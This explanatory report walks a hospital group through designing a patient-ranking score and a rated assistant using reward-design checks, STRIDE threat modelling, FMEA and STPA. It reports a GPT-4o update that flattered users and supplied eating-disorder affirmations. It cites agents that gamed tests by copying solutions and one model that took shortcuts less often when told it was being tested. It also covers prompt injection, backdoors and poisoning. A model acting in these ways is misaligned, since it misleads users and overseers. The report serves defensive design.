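In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal much like the hospital's ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how somebody pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which it supplied.

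OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. Its 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data, and changes to how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

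The tests before release mostly looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings as the training, so it was likely to share their errors, and a model that had learned to please people would probably do well in it.

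OpenAI first changed the model's system prompt and then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to give its testers' impressions more weight, and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when user trials look good.

### How often current models do it

Most measurements of reward hacking in current models concern agents that carry out tasks such as programming, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a program works. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs from five sets of tasks in which agents had passed a test. Language models judged the record of each run and counted it as reward hacking only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut and that the shortcut was relevant to its grade.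 Two of the researchers also labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the language models' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

The biggest changes were on SWEBench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The table shows the share of the compared tasks where at least one of a model's passing runs involved confirmed reward hacking.

| Model | Tasks compared | Share with reward hacking |
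|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Many agents had found the official solution in the project's version history and copied it. Luo and colleagues don't credit the later fall in cheating to better-behaved models, because the test set-ups differed and the newest models may have had less access to that history. A model that stops cheating may also fail a task and so drop out of the comparison, but this can't explain most of the fall, because on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4.

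How often models are found to cheat varies widely with the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed 57% of the seven agents' final solutions as reward hacking, with rates from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement about research, an automated auditor flagged none of the official submissions from four newer models. The researchers attribute this partly to careful design of the tasks and instructions. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports on a tracker that the safety firm Gray Swan launched in December. The tracker runs models through 25 scenarios, and cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

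Low rates of shortcut-taking may partly reflect models recognising a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a planted shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made hardly any difference to Fable 5.1.

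The hospital group can't use these rates to predict how often its assistant would flatter patients, but the rates suggest that removing a shortcut is safer than asking a model not to use it. A prompt about producing valid results lowered the rate in *BAITBENCH* by only about six percentage points. Removing a shortcut also takes some care. After Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a protected solution, an agent found a readable copy of a withheld test elsewhere in one of seven new attempts.

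### Comparing the objective's ranking with people's

A team can look for some shortcuts before it has a model. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for *reward functions*, the formulas that score what a system does. Several need only the formula and a few imagined outcomes.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" examines the reward functions in ten published studies of self-driving cars by comparing two imagined trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the car to stay parked, but of the nine studies that gave enough information to calculate the rewards, seven had reward functions that scored the crash higher.

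The next check asks how much risk a formula tolerates. Let p be the chance of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked earn the same points on average:

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes).

G is the total number of points for a trip. The lower p is, the more danger the formula accepts. Knox and colleagues converted each p into a distance driven per crash. None of the nine formulas required a car to be safer than a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest still made driving worthwhile for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

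One reason to keep the crash penalty low is that a car that has barely learned to drive might otherwise learn to stay parked forever. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a car that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

Another check is whether the objective awards points for a method when the team cares about a result. Of the 19 studies surveyed, 13 did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. A penalty for changing lanes can discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian. The team should also look for bad outcomes that the formula leaves out, since these don't affect the score. A car that earns points only for progress, for example, gets none for braking gently for its passengers. The opposite mistake is to count something twice, as when one penalty covers collisions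 and another covers repairs.

Eight of the teams explained how they arrived at their formulas, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This may remove obvious faults, but Knox and colleagues warn that the resulting formula may suit only the conditions in which the team tested it.

### The assistant that patients rate

The hospital group could begin by asking how an assistant would behave if it were very good at earning ratings and nothing else. The assistant could agree that patients had whatever illness they already suspected, or reassure everyone. If it controlled when the rating box appeared, it could show the box only after cheerful conversations. It could also send dissatisfied patients to the telephone line before they had a chance to rate it. The group can prevent the last two behaviours by having separate software choose conversations at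 random and send the rating requests.

The group can compare rankings without a model. Nurses could write three answers to each of fifty common questions. Volunteers would rate the answers as if they were the patient, and other nurses would rank them by what would be best for the patient's health. Suppose a man who feels well asks whether he can stop taking his blood-pressure tablets. One answer agrees that he can, another explains why he should carry on and offers a call with a pharmacist, and the third just gives a phone number. If the volunteers give the most stars to the answer that agrees with him, tuning on ratings would push the assistant towards telling people they can stop their treatment.

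Suppose a patient with chest pain gives five stars for reassurance and three for being told to ring a nurse. Most patients will rate the answer straight away, before they know whether it was right, so dangerous reassurance also gets five stars and the ratings favour reassurance however great the danger. If the group waited a week and wrong reassurance got one star, p would be (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), or one half, so the assistant would still get higher ratings on average by reassuring patients whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong.

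If doctors would accept reassurance only when it was right 999 times in 1,000, a wrong answer would have to count as −1,995 on a scale that stops at five, which no star rating can express. The group should have the system respond to a fixed list of symptoms with the emergency number, however patients feel about it, rather than base this decision on ratings.

Ratings leave out other problems too. A patient who ends up in hospital may never rate the conversation that delayed treatment. Patients who find typing difficult will give few ratings, so the assistant would adapt to everyone else. A wrong answer may take up the time of a nurse, who doesn't rate the assistant, the next day.

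The group might therefore do best not to maximise ratings. Instead, it could use low ratings to choose conversations for a nurse to read, since, as OpenAI says, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The developers could then correct the faults the nurse found.

If the group does tune the assistant on ratings, it should first settle on a stopping rule. After each round, nurses could grade a random sample of answers from the tuned assistant and the saved original, without knowing which is which. Tuning would stop when the nurses' grades stopped rising, even if patients' ratings were still going up. If the grades fell below the original's, the group would restore the original. The developers must never train on these grades, or they would become a target too. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original answers, but in the experiments by Gao and colleagues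 this had much the same effect as stopping early, so the group would still need a stopping rule.

### Do such failures appear only in training?

An engineer might object that nobody finds these failures by thinking about them. Probably nobody would think to list "picks up radio signals from nearby computers" among the risks of an oscillator. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that extremal Goodhart is especially hard to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system gets stronger. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that self-driving is too complex for people to work out by hand whether a reward function encourages unwanted behaviour, and that the field needs automatic ways to generate critical situations.

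The objection holds for the evolved circuit, but several of the other failures would have taken very little foresight to predict. Anyone who added up the points for two imaginary trips could have found the seven formulas that favoured a crash. The designers of the boat race could have asked whether a boat might collect bonuses without finishing. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in that model, but the company had no test for sycophancy and no rule that would have stopped the release.

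These failures are easier to spot afterwards, and a team that worries about every possible shortcut will worry about many that never matter. Knox and colleagues applied their checks to finished formulas and didn't test whether teams that use them design better ones. But the checks take little work. The hospital group could run the comparison with human-written answers in a couple of weeks and learn whether patients reward false reassurance. It wouldn't learn which phrases a tuned assistant would end up using or how quickly the assistant's answers would get worse, so the group would still need the nurses' grades during training.

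## Security methods: data-flow diagrams, STRIDE and their versions for machine learning

Even if the hospital group chooses a good target for the score and a sensible objective for the assistant, somebody could still alter the records used to train the score, or get the assistant to reveal another patient's test results. Security teams usually look for threats like these by drawing a diagram of the system and checking each part. The best-known method is Microsoft's STRIDE, and several methods for machine learning build on it.

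### Drawing the hospital's systems

A data-flow diagram has five kinds of element: outside parties, processes that do something with data, data stores, the flows between them, and trust boundaries. Data or control crosses a trust boundary when it passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees. *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) points out that this simplicity makes the diagrams easy to adopt but has significant drawbacks. For example, an arrow from the patient records to the score doesn't show which patients hardly appear in those records.

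In its sketch, the hospital group assumes that it will rent a language model from a supplier, which will also tune it. The sketch has four outside parties (clinic staff, coordinators, patients and the supplier), two processes (the scoring program and the assistant) and three stores (the patient records, the ranking and a log of conversations). Nine data flows connect them.

| From | To | What moves | Crosses a trust boundary? |
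|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic staff | Patient records | Diagnoses, notes, bills | Yes |
| Patient records | Scoring program | At least a year of records per patient | No |
| Scoring program | Ranking | Scores | No |
| Ranking | Coordinators | Patients in order | Yes |
| Patients | Assistant, and back | Questions, pasted letters, ratings; answers | Yes |
| Patient records | Assistant | Appointments and letters | Yes |
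| Assistant | Supplier, and back | The question and any records needed to answer it; a draft answer | Yes |
| Assistant | Conversation log | Conversations and ratings | No |
| Conversation log | Supplier | Rated conversations for tuning | Yes |

The boundary between the patient records and the assistant is the easiest to miss because both run on the group's own computers. The assistant acts on text that any patient can type, so the records system shouldn't trust its requests as much as a nurse's.

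The second row is debatable. Marshall and colleagues advise teams to assume that their training data has been tampered with. A team that followed this advice would add a boundary between the patient records and the scoring program, and would check the records before training on them.

### Taking each element through STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) divides STRIDE into four steps. The team draws the diagram and lists its security assumptions, matches each element to the categories that apply to it, looks for specific security threats in each category, and writes them down. The standard handbook provides twelve tree-shaped checklists for the third step.

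| Category | What happens | Elements to check | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as another person or program | Outside parties, processes | A stranger logs in as a patient |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or software without permission | Processes, stores, flows | A clerk moves a cousin up the ranking |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | Outside parties, processes | A coordinator strikes a patient off the list and denies it |
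| Information disclosure | Someone sees private data | Processes, stores, flows | An employee of the supplier reads patients' questions |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | Processes, stores, flows | A script floods the assistant with questions |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers meant for others | Processes | A patient gets the assistant to open any record |

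Even this small sketch has 56 element-category pairs. Analysts usually shorten the work by grouping similar elements, so that a point about eavesdropping on one flow covers all similar flows. The team then records each security threat with a planned response. It might start with these three threats.

The first is elevation of privilege at the assistant. If the assistant can search every record and only a written instruction restricts it to the right one, a patient may be able to prompt it to open a neighbour's. The group should have ordinary software fetch the logged-in user's letters and give the assistant only those.

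The second is repudiation by a coordinator. The purpose statement allows coordinators to depart from the ranking if they record why, but if the whole office shares one login, a coordinator can deny having made an entry. The group needs personal logins and a log that coordinators can add to but not edit.

The third is information disclosure to the supplier, which would receive patients' questions and parts of their records. The group could remove names before sending anything and require the supplier to delete the text after answering. It could also remove the last flow in the table by not tuning the assistant on ratings, an option it already had other reasons to consider.

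### A small attack tree

An attack tree starts from something an attacker wants and branches into the ways of getting it. Here is one for the assistant:

```
Learn another patient's diagnosis
|
|-- Log in as that patient (needs both)
|     |-- Get the password
|     |-- Get the code sent to the patient's phone
|
|-- Misuse one's own account (needs both)
|     |-- The assistant can open any record
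|     |-- A message gets it to ignore its instructions
|
|-- Read the conversation log at the supplier
```

The three main branches are alternatives, so an attacker needs only one. Each of the first two requires two conditions, so the group can block it by removing either one. Nobody can know before testing a model which messages would get it to ignore its instructions. But if ordinary software chooses the record, the second branch fails whatever the message contains.

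*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) does this on a larger scale for a healthcare assistant. It starts with a STRIDE analysis of every element, sorts the results into conventional attacks such as stolen passwords, attacks on the model, and conversational attacks, and uses them to build trees that include defences. People may also find more security threats with attack trees than with misuse cases. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) cites two experiments in which they did, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in at least one of them.

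### Attacks special to machine learning

Researchers have published many attacks on models, and a designer needs to know which ones a given design would allow. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work on AI in companies how much access outsiders have to their data and models. Each of the six attacks they considered was possible against some of these companies, but researchers often assume more access than outsiders usually have.

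In *data poisoning*, an attacker changes the training data so that the model learns something wrong. A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Almost 72% of the respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data, and under 7% said it was public. Of 16 research papers on poisoning, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the data, but Grosse and colleagues found that companies took either very little or a lot of their data from public sources, and seldom an amount in that range.

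The hospital's ratings are an exception. If the assistant gets only a few ratings a day, one person with several accounts could easily supply a fifth of them and use them to favour answers that recommend a particular clinic. This attack is possible because the assistant is designed to learn directly from users. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, where a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations was posting abuse within a day.

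Building on someone else's model is another such choice, because an attacker who has planted a backdoor in the supplier's model needs no access to the hospital. Almost half of Grosse's respondents adapted models that others had made.

*Evasion* changes a model's input without changing the model itself. For example, a family doctor might add a diagnosis to move a patient up the ranking. If the group later retrains the score on the same records, the extra diagnosis also poisons the new model. About 35% of respondents gave outsiders enough access to attempt evasion without seeing inside the model, but only 4% also let them see inside it. Evasion is easier when the people who gain from an output also supply the input, and easier still when they can see the result and try again.

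In *model theft*, an attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on them. Most published attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries. About 12% of respondents set a query limit in that range, and another 17% allowed more or had no limit. Marshall and colleagues ask whether a model returns raw confidence scores or other output that its task doesn't require, because detailed outputs make copying easier. The coordinators need to know the order of the patients but not a probability for each one.

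Other attacks reveal information about the training data. In *membership inference*, an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in it. The group would train the score only on patients with a long-term illness, so membership alone would reveal that somebody has one. *Model inversion* goes further and reconstructs private details. *STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) proposes that observing the model's behaviour should reveal no more about a patient than if the group had replaced that patient's record with a random one before training. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, fails this standard because it stores past patients' records and predicts by looking up the most similar ones, so anyone who receives the model also receives the records.

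The survey did not cover prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a pasted letter. The patient who pastes the letter may not know the instruction is there, because someone else may have added it. Prompt injection is dangerous when a system that reads strangers' text can also access private records or take actions. A hidden instruction might make an assistant explain a letter badly, and might also make it cancel appointments if it has that ability.

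Grosse and colleagues recruited their respondents in 2023, largely through social media and online communities. They asked about access, not whether an attack would succeed. The percentages are therefore a rough guide to which attacks deserve attention first, and a team's own diagram is a better guide.

### How the versions for machine learning differ

The adaptations differ mainly in how they prompt a team to think of security threats. Ordinary STRIDE, for example, treats the conversation log like any other data store, which somebody might change, read or make unavailable. Its six categories don't prompt the team to consider that the assistant will learn from the log.

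Marshall and colleagues supply questions for this purpose, such as how the team would attack the training data to harm a competitor. The hospital group would probably think of fake patients within minutes. The guidance also pairs most attacks on models with an older kind of attack, so security engineers can discuss the problem without first learning data science. Recovering training data, for instance, is a form of information disclosure.

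Mauri and Damiani's method, STRIDE-AI, starts from what a machine-learning project produces, such as raw data, labelled data and the model's outputs. The team works out how each could fail, which security property the failure would violate, and which STRIDE category corresponds to that property. The conversation log is labelled data, which fails if somebody changes enough labels. This violates its integrity, so the category is tampering.

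The method was tried on a renewable-energy company that predicts equipment failures. Devices at the power stations sign each reading, which prevents outsiders from inserting false ones. But the company adds the labels later, so the signatures don't stop anyone from changing a label. The hospital group would have the same gap if it checked that the conversations were genuine but didn't check the ratings.

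(Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, use the same name for a different framework, meant for generative AI. They report that it helped them cut the success rate of attacks on one chatbot from 80% to 15% in a sandbox.)

*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, instead lists 78 risks under nine components of a typical system, from the raw data to the outputs. Unlike STRIDE, the list covers engineering mistakes as well as attacks. One risk is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs return as its inputs. The assistant's answers would return in this way as training material. The score has a similar loop, because of the decision dependency that nurses' visits create.

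Shostack + Friends' *Threat Model Thursday* reviews the list and describes it as closer to a library than to a prompt like STRIDE. Some entries overlap, and it isn't clear when a risk belongs under data confidentiality and when under storage. The review also notes that using the list looks like a longer project than a STRIDE session. For now, the hospital group could read only the entries on raw data, where its plans are firmest. For the assistant, it could turn to BIML's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), which adapts the list to language models.

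*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates part of the search for security threats. A team first adds items such as prompts and ready-made models to its data-flow diagram. The tool then uses public catalogues to help the team find threats, which the team analyses with attack graphs.

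*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) describes one of those catalogues, MITRE ATLAS, as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, which includes real incidents and demonstrations by security teams. A team can use it to check whether anyone has carried out an attack the team has imagined. OWASP, a software security foundation, publishes a broader guide to AI security. It also publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models, which is short enough to read aloud in a meeting.

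### Three methods on one company's system

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used OWASP's ten risks to compare three methods on a real system that a small or medium-sized company had built to read customers' emails and write market reports for them, partly with language models. The researchers analysed the parts that used a language model and the data flowing in and out of those parts.

The AI-as-a-Service framework gives STRIDE-based lists for groups of assets, and ADMIn covers attacks on datasets, models and inputs. The third method is ThreatFinderAI. The table shows which risks each method uncovered, with an example of what each risk could mean for the hospital's assistant.

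| OWASP risk | At the hospital | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A sentence in a pasted letter redirects the assistant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | An answer includes someone else's details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | The rented model has a backdoor | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | False ratings teach the assistant bad advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
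| Improper output handling | The booking system runs whatever the assistant writes | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | The assistant cancels appointments with nobody checking | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | A patient obtains the hidden instructions | No | No | No |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Someone plants a false leaflet among the documents the assistant searches | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
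| Misinformation | The assistant gives a wrong dose | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | A script runs up a huge bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method found more than four of the nine relevant risks. The methods did best on attacks through the model's inputs and training data. They missed supply-chain risks, although the company relied on outside language models, and the harm that follows when people or other software depend too much on the model's output.

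Seven of the company's developers then read a summary and rated the methods. They rated ThreatFinderAI highest on every question and gave all three methods their lowest marks for finding problems that involve people as well as technology. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said that the team on its own wouldn't have caught data leaking through cloud services.

The study compared the methods on only one system. The researchers also had to translate each method's findings into OWASP's categories, and they left out unclear matches, which may have made the gaps look bigger. The developers judged the methods from a report, without using them. Even so, the methods missed risks on a published list of ten, so the hospital group should read that list itself, whichever method it picks.

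### How much the analysts miss

Besides the gaps in the methods themselves, the people using them also miss many threats. Scandariato and colleagues studied 57 master's students, in 14 teams, who applied STRIDE to an online newspaper system over three years of a university course. Two of the researchers decided which security threats in the handbook's checklists applied to the system, then compared them with the teams' reports.

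In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct security threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Finding each correct threat took about half an hour of one person's time, or about an hour including the write-up. On average, the teams found 36% of the threats they could have found. In the third year, when the system had login and access controls, they found 31%. Results varied widely between teams, with one finding 53 threats and missing 2, and another finding 8 and missing 52. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats.

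The students found the method fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had overlooked. A hospital group that finished its 56 pairs in an afternoon might feel equally confident. Experienced engineers might do better, since the study covered only students working on a single system. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports similar values for one version of STRIDE, but warns against comparing the two studies directly because the conditions differed.

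The exercise still helped the third-year teams, who wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four teams assumed that users would log in but didn't specify how. Afterwards, they specified hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted connections and sessions that expire. Some of the new requirements were too detailed for an early stage, which the researchers attribute partly to the diagrams.

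It is less clear how much the diagrams themselves help. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students in two countries a list of real and invented security threats and asked them which were real. Some of the students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. They considered the data-flow diagram more useful when they had both, but it made no significant difference to how well they judged the list. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues add that written descriptions of the system and the threats sometimes helped more.

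The experiment doesn't show that drawing is a waste of time, because judging somebody else's list of threats is a different task from finding them. Drawing the hospital's systems made the group ask what the assistant can reach. The group should attach a page of prose to the sketch, because a reader who wasn't at the meeting won't understand the arrows.

### What a sketch is enough for

Scandariato and colleagues argue that STRIDE needs an early sketch of the system but not a complete design, because security threats depend on choices such as whether to keep all the data in one place. The hospital group can already see who can write to the training data, which private data the assistant can reach, what data leaves the building, and which outside suppliers it depends on. These are also the easiest to change now.

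The list of assumptions is particularly useful this early. In a finished system, an analyst who assumes that the connections use encryption can check. Before the system is built, each assumption is a requirement, and somebody has to make sure that the builders meet it. An assumption such as "The assistant sees only the records of the patient who has logged in" therefore belongs in the proposal.

Other questions have to wait until the group has a design. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) includes a questionnaire that helps people without expertise in attacks on machine learning rank those attacks for their own system. The group could say how easily a patient can manipulate the assistant's input, but it couldn't yet describe the model's architecture. It will also have trouble telling real security threats from imaginary ones. Mbaka and Tuma give the example of a stranger submitting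 code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This can't happen if the project's owners have switched on a particular protection. The hospital's sketch contains no such details, so the group should mark doubtful entries as open and return to them when it has a design.

### Why a wrong objective doesn't show up

Changing the score's target from cost to nurses' assessments of need would probably be the group's most important decision in the project, but it would change only one label in the data-flow diagram and perhaps add an arrow. The diagram shows the scoring program as a circle, without its objective, and STRIDE users examine what might happen to the program without asking what it is supposed to compute.

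The STRIDE categories have the same limitation. Mauri and Damiani pair each one with a security property that an attacker could violate, such as authenticity for spoofing and integrity for tampering. An accurate cost score, built on genuine records and seen only by the coordinators, violates none of these properties. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, a security threat counted as correct only if it matched an item in the handbook's checklists, so a student who objected that the newspaper system served the wrong purpose would have lost marks for precision.

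STRIDE-AI comes closest to covering the problem. Mauri and Damiani include a project's requirements among the things that can fail, and say this may happen when a team writes them in isolation from the circumstances that made the model necessary. That describes the cost target quite well. But they have to assign the failure to a STRIDE category, and they choose denial of service, the category for loss of availability. They define availability as producing useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise, and a cost score would probably meet that definition. Their 2022 paper adds questions about what an asset is for and what it must not do. These could start the right discussion, but any failure it identified would still have to be assigned to one of the six categories.

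Security engineers designed these methods to find attacks, but a manager may take a completed STRIDE table as proof that someone has examined the whole system. The hospital group can reduce that risk by writing next to each process on the sketch what it predicts or maximises and who chose that. Everyone at the security review, including people who have never seen the purpose statement, would then read a note such as "Predicts cost; chosen because billing had the figures".

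## Safety-engineering methods: FMEA and STPA

Safety engineers start from a harm, or from the ways a part can fail, and don't need to assume an attacker as STRIDE users do. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) traces the discipline to the Second World War, when military operators recognised that many accidents came from avoidable flaws in the design of equipment and in how people had to use it. Two of its methods, FMEA and STPA, suit early work on machine learning because a team can use them while the design is still easy to change.

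### FMEA, one step at a time

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s. A team lists the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each one, the team records how it could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure and how anyone would notice. The team then scores the entries, usually combining three scores into a risk priority number, to decide what to fix first.

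Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA to an image generator and looked for four kinds of failure. A step might not happen at all, do too little, do too much, or do something nobody intended. For the hospital's score, a first table might look like this:

| Step | Failure | Effect | Cause | How to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the records | One clinic's records don't arrive | Its patients look healthier than they are | The clinic changed its software | Count the records from each clinic every month |
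| Set aside patients with under a year of records | The program also removes patients who changed clinics | They get neither a score nor an assessment by hand | The program treats a transfer as a new registration | Compare the number removed with the number of new patients |
| Predict each patient's need | Patients with rare illnesses score too low | They miss out on places | The training data included few of them | Have nurses assess a sample |
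| Read the notes before deciding | A coordinator skips some files | A mistake in the ranking stands | Too many files arrive on the same day | Log which files coordinators open |

Looking for a step that does too much reveals the patients who changed clinics. For the image generator, the search for unintended behaviour showed that a filter that removes non-English text from the training data might fail to recognise new English words and remove them too. Marginalised groups often coin such words, so the generator might be unable to draw what artists from those groups asked for. Rismani and colleagues listed 22 failures across six steps of data preparation, and 12 of them had clear social or ethical consequences.

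*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version for AI that also covers human and organisational causes, such as unclear rules about whom to alert. For example, a coordinator who notices a very odd score might not know whom to tell.

Each row of an FMEA table describes a fault in a single step, so the team can easily miss harm that arises from interactions between steps that each work correctly. The team also has to describe each step's function correctly. If the team had copied "predict each patient's cost" from the proposal, an accurate cost score would have counted as a success.

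### STPA: losses, hazards and constraints

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works backwards from harm and rests on Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. As Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) summarise the theory in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with poor control among parts that each work as designed. The cars stranded on Washington's ferries were an example.

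The analysis has four steps. In the first, the team lists *losses*, meaning the loss of anything that the people involved value, and then the hazards that could lead to them. For the score, a short list might be:

- L1: A patient comes to harm at home.
- L2: Patients in poor or remote districts get less help than others with equal need.
- L3: Somebody learns private facts about a patient's health.
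- H1: A patient who needs nursing at home isn't getting it (leads to L1 and L2).
- H2: A score reaches someone outside the coordinators' team (leads to L3).

The team then turns each hazard into a *constraint*, a condition that the system must meet. For H1, the constraint is that every patient who needs nursing at home gets it. The group can't meet this with 400 places, however good its model is. It could hire more nurses or settle for a weaker constraint, that somebody regularly checks on each patient who needs help but has no place. The current proposal doesn't assign anyone to do these checks.

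### Who controls what

In the second step, the team draws the *control structure*. A controller is a person, an organisation or a program whose decisions constrain something else. Its *control actions* go down the diagram to whatever it controls, and feedback comes back up. The team also records the assumptions behind each controller's decisions.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback | What the decisions take for granted |
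|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets the number of places and the rule for reviewing them | Monthly totals of visits and emergency admissions | A patient who falls in the ranking is recovering |
| Model | Ranks patients for the coordinators | Clinic records | The records reflect patients' need |
| Coordinator | Offers, refuses or ends a place | The ranking and the clinic notes | The notes give a full picture |
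| Nurse | Visits and treats patients | What patients say and how they are coping | Visits will continue for as long as a patient needs them |

Suppose nurses keep their notes in a separate system that the coordinators can't open and the model doesn't use. The nurses then know more about these patients than anyone else listed in the table, but their knowledge doesn't reach the coordinators or the model.

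### Unsafe control actions

The third step is to go through each control action and work out when it could cause a hazard. An action can be absent, wrong, mistimed, out of order, too long or stopped too early. All of these examples lead to H1:

| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Absent | The model leaves a new patient off the ranking, and nobody assesses the patient by hand |
| Wrong | The model ranks a very ill patient low because the patient rarely reaches a clinic |
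| Mistimed | The manager approves extra winter places in February |
| Out of order | The manager stops accepting doctors' letters before the trial has shown that the score works |
| Too long | A nurse keeps visiting a patient who has recovered, while others wait |
| Stopped too early | A coordinator ends a place because the patient has been well, when the visits were the reason |

An action is unsafe only in certain circumstances, so each entry has to state them. For example, ending a patient's place is the right decision when the patient really has recovered.

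### A harm with no broken part

A coordinator can end a patient's place too early without breaking any rule. Suppose the manager has coordinators review any patient who falls below 400th in the ranking, which seems a fair way to free up places. A woman with heart failure gets a nurse in March. The nurse notices early when her legs swell and arranges by phone for a doctor to change her tablets, so she never needs to visit the clinic. The nurse records all of this in the nurses' own system.

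By September the clinic's records show six uneventful months, and the model ranks her 900th. A coordinator reads her clinic notes, as the rules require, finds nothing worrying and withdraws her place. In November an ambulance takes her to hospital.

Everyone did what the group had specified. The nurse gave good care, the manager's rule treated all patients alike, and the coordinator read the notes and recorded a reason. The model's prediction was reasonable for someone with those records. Such a patient loses her place sooner when her nurse is better.

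The purpose statement had already noted that visits might push patients down the ranking. Training the model to predict how patients would fare without a nurse wouldn't solve this, because the model would in effect compare the woman with patients who had six quiet months and no nurse, most of whom would be fine.

The fourth step is to identify *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. In the woman's case, the nurse's notes never reached the coordinator, who took a low rank as a sign of recovery, and the manager's rule depended on rank alone. Equipment can also fail. For example, if the group connected the two record systems, the connection might break for a week without anybody noticing.

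The scenarios suggest some simple requirements. Coordinators should speak to the nurse before ending a place, and somebody should phone the patient two weeks after the visits stop. The team then has to analyse the new arrangement. If nurses had to agree before a place could end, they might keep visiting patients they were fond of, and those places would never become free.

### A sepsis warning, an insulin controller and an image generator

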